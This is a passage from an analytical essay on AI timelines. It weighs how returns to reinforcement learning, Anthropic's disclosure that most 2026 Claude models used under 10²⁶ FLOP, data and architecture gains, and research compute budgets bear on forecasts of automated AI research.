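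Ord's figure of one third is within this range, but so are values twice as large. The uncertainty comes mostly from GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published.

### Three views of what this does to timelines

Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the poor returns to RL lengthen timelines. He adds that once cheap RL scaling ends, most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every use of the model.

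For automated research, that turns part of the requirement from a one-time cost into a running cost. Ord uses a conversion in which matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. At that rate, an attempt at an experiment would cost $10,000 instead of $10, and a laboratory running thousands of agents would pay that thousands of times. If prices fell tenfold each year, it would take three years to offset the increase.

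How much the split changes forecast dates depends on how quickly compute grows. The 1,000-fold and 178-fold figures in the table differ by a factor of 5.6, which a developer would cover in about 15 months if training compute grew fourfold a year and methods stayed the same. Nesov expects growth to slow by a factor of about three in 2027 to 2029. Frontier training compute had been growing about 14-fold every two years, partly because developers increased their spending sixfold over the same period. If spending kept rising at that rate, a training system would cost $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. If spending stayed flat, cheaper hardware alone would increase compute about 2.2-fold every two years, and a 5.6-fold increase would take more than four years. Returns to RL therefore matter much more to someone who expects automation in the 2030s than to someone who expects it in 2027.

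Nesov draws a different conclusion from Ord's numbers, arguing that if RL scales more slowly than pretraining and developers use both on a similar scale, RL makes little difference to the long-run pace, however much slower it is. In the two-route model, RL still raises the gain per tenfold increase by a third, because the two kinds of compute contribute separately. Nesov's argument is closer to a case in which they are substitutes. The best split would then shift towards whichever kind scales better, and RL's contribution to the pace would shrink towards zero.

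But Nesov expects RL to remain important, because it teaches skills that ordinary text cannot. Even if the best split were 5% RL for skills that both routes can teach, 70% of compute might still go to RL for skills that only RL can teach. Nesov also expects natural text to run short at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP of pretraining. After that, a developer would move towards the last row of the table, and slow returns to RL would slow overall progress. The disagreement between the two views depends mainly on whether pretraining stalls. Ord's pessimism requires that it does, and OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 suggests that it has not yet.

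A more optimistic argument is that automating AI research may not require a model that is better at everything. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that laboratories could aim RL at research and development and get AI researchers equal to the best humans while other abilities barely improve. Nesov similarly argued after o1 came out that AI might only need to be a competent engineer that can scale up and refine a design by experiment, without being especially good at developing new concepts. On this view, the relevant b is the return to RL on research tasks, which could be much higher than the return on a general index. If b only equalled a, a 1,000-fold requirement would fall to 32-fold.

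The published tests only partly support this. The ratio b/a was about the same for time horizons as for the general index, and o3's large lead over o1 on OpenAI's pull requests did not extend to PaperBench. These results date from early 2025, before developers had bought many environments built around machine-learning work, so they may understate current returns. The argument also depends on engineering skill being enough. If research judgement is the constraint, RL on checkable tasks reduces the compute needed for part of the job but not for the whole job.

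### Frontier models trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

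This is far below what outsiders had assumed. Nesov had estimated that 2026 hardware would allow a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 40 times as much. *Over eight months of progress in two* put Mythos at around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's total compute. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* reached the same figure by applying the 6ND rule to the model's likely size of 1.2 trillion active parameters, with 120 training tokens per parameter.

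Those guesses may still be right about Mythos. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest models having used more compute, and thinks Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 did. The models below the threshold would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but now suggests a smaller model, with about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter.

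With those numbers, pretraining would take about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At most 27% of a 10²⁶ FLOP budget would remain for RL, enough for about 38 million attempts of 200,000 tokens each. Nesov chose the model's size to fit the disclosure, so the 27% is not independent evidence for the 25% in the two-route model. Still, the calculation shows that a total under 10²⁶ FLOP can include a great deal of practice on coding tasks.

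The disclosure lowers any estimate of required compute that a forecaster based on larger guesses. If a model with a given time horizon used 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁷, every estimate based on that model falls tenfold. But a final run's total leaves out the compute used to train any teacher model. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos's pretrained model, in which case a newcomer without such a teacher could not reach the same result with 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often models are trained this way.

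According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in methods, which he thinks now accounts for most of the growth in capability. He expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it.

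Kaplan considers loss a better guide to capability than FLOP, but Anthropic's figures, as reported by 机器之心, show no constant ratio between reductions in loss and gains on its capability index. Loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, yet the index rose by almost the same amount each time, 4.7 points and then 4.8. A forecaster who applied the second step's ratio to the first would have predicted a rise of only about 0.9 points.

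The 10²⁶ FLOP line also matters legally, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use it to define frontier models. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. backslashN worries that international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters would fail if dangerous models need so little compute. Nesov replies that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model at its level would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and one at the level of Fable 5.2 would take more.

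### Gains from better data and better models

Better methods lower the compute needed even if the split stays the same, so it helps to know what kind of improvements they are. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one open model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of recipe and collection. They couldn't compare losses because the training texts differed, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

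At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better model design raised it 3.7-fold. These multiply to a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year. The two were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

These results are hard to use in estimating the compute needed, because the models used only a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from weaker text without learning less from better text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times. Gains from model design may instead be greater for large models, because much of that work was meant to keep large runs stable and affordable, and its benefits barely show up in tests on small models.

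Nesov also objects more generally to multiplying such gains over many years. If a farm grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after, it does not have 1,000 times more fruit. Similarly, filtering that helps a small model may not help its larger successor, and a post-training trick may help only with benchmarks that people later stop using. Nesov cites a direct comparison in which six years of changes to the Transformer, the standard language-model design, added up to a fivefold gain. That is close to Patel and Han's figure of 3.7, and both are far below what would result from the threefold or fourfold gain a year that some forecasts assume. Another commenter replied that most improvements keep working at larger scales, and pointed to results in which gains compounded for at least three years.

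RL complicates the distinction between data and compute, because laboratories reuse successful rollouts as training text. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, but they consider it a crucial question because filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. If rollouts are good training text, part of the benefit of RL will appear in later models' pretraining, and a value of b estimated from a single model will be too low.

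### Compute for experiments

An estimate of the compute needed for the final training run also leaves out the compute used in the research that made the run possible. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than half of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

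By a rough calculation, one run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs a small fraction of the research bill. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The research bill of at least $4.45 billion would pay for more than 30 such runs in six months. RL tends to use chips less efficiently, but even if that doubled the cost, one run would be about 6% of the bill. Total spending is also growing quickly. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives a figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

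Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. The company estimated that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety from 13 to 20 July 2026. It also gave a figure of about 12%, which news reports interpret differently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute used by AI-driven research, while IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety.

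If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven work took a smaller share of the compute than of the tasks. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with another Claude model judging the level of automation. The EconoTimes and IT之家 figures are a month apart and measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

Neither report separates experiments from final runs, or pretraining from RL, and estimating the compute needed for each route requires those figures. Reporting rules could make pretraining and RL even harder to separate. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regular disclosures in which work on capabilities includes experiments, data generation, training and the internal inference that supports them. They count RL rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations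 and coding agents. A laboratory that reported only "training" and "internal inference" would therefore split its RL compute between the two.

Experiment compute matters even more once AI does part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI made researchers' labour four times as productive, progress would be 2.1 times as fast if experiment compute stayed the same, and four times as fast if it also quadrupled. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its staff more productive, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the company's acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to under half. So a model capable of automating research engineering would not produce the expected speed-up in a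 laboratory that lacked the chips to run its experiments, and a requirement stated only as training FLOP omits the compute needed for those experiments.

### How current forecasting models treat reinforcement learning

Many forecasts now extend a trend in capability instead of estimating the compute needed. RL then affects the forecast only through the slope of the trend. For example, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Extending the faster trend assumes that whatever caused the speedup will continue. A forecaster who thinks much of the speedup came from RL's low starting point should use a slope between the old and new ones.

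Other models keep compute as an input but have no separate term for RL. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates METR's time horizon to training compute, experiment compute and a multiplier for better methods. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its AI models had grown at about the same rate. In the paper's model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew at less than a third of its earlier rate, as Nesov expects with flat spending, a horizon that had doubled every five months would double about every 17 months.

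In a model like this, RL's effect depends on what the forecaster counts as training compute. If the forecaster counts only pretraining, gains from RL look like better methods. The shift from a 1% to a 25% RL share would look like a 2.2-fold improvement in efficiency, and the forecaster might expect another one every year or two. If the forecaster also counts RL, the same shift makes each FLOP look more productive for a while. Either way, a trend estimated during the shift is too steep once the shift ends.

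Broader divisions of AI progress have the same problem. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of progress to better algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and spending on data. Learning to train on checkable tasks was an algorithmic advance, but most of the gains that followed also needed more RL compute and environments. A forecaster who assigns all of those gains to algorithms will expect AI researchers to speed them up, but faster researchers would help much less if chips and environments were the limit.
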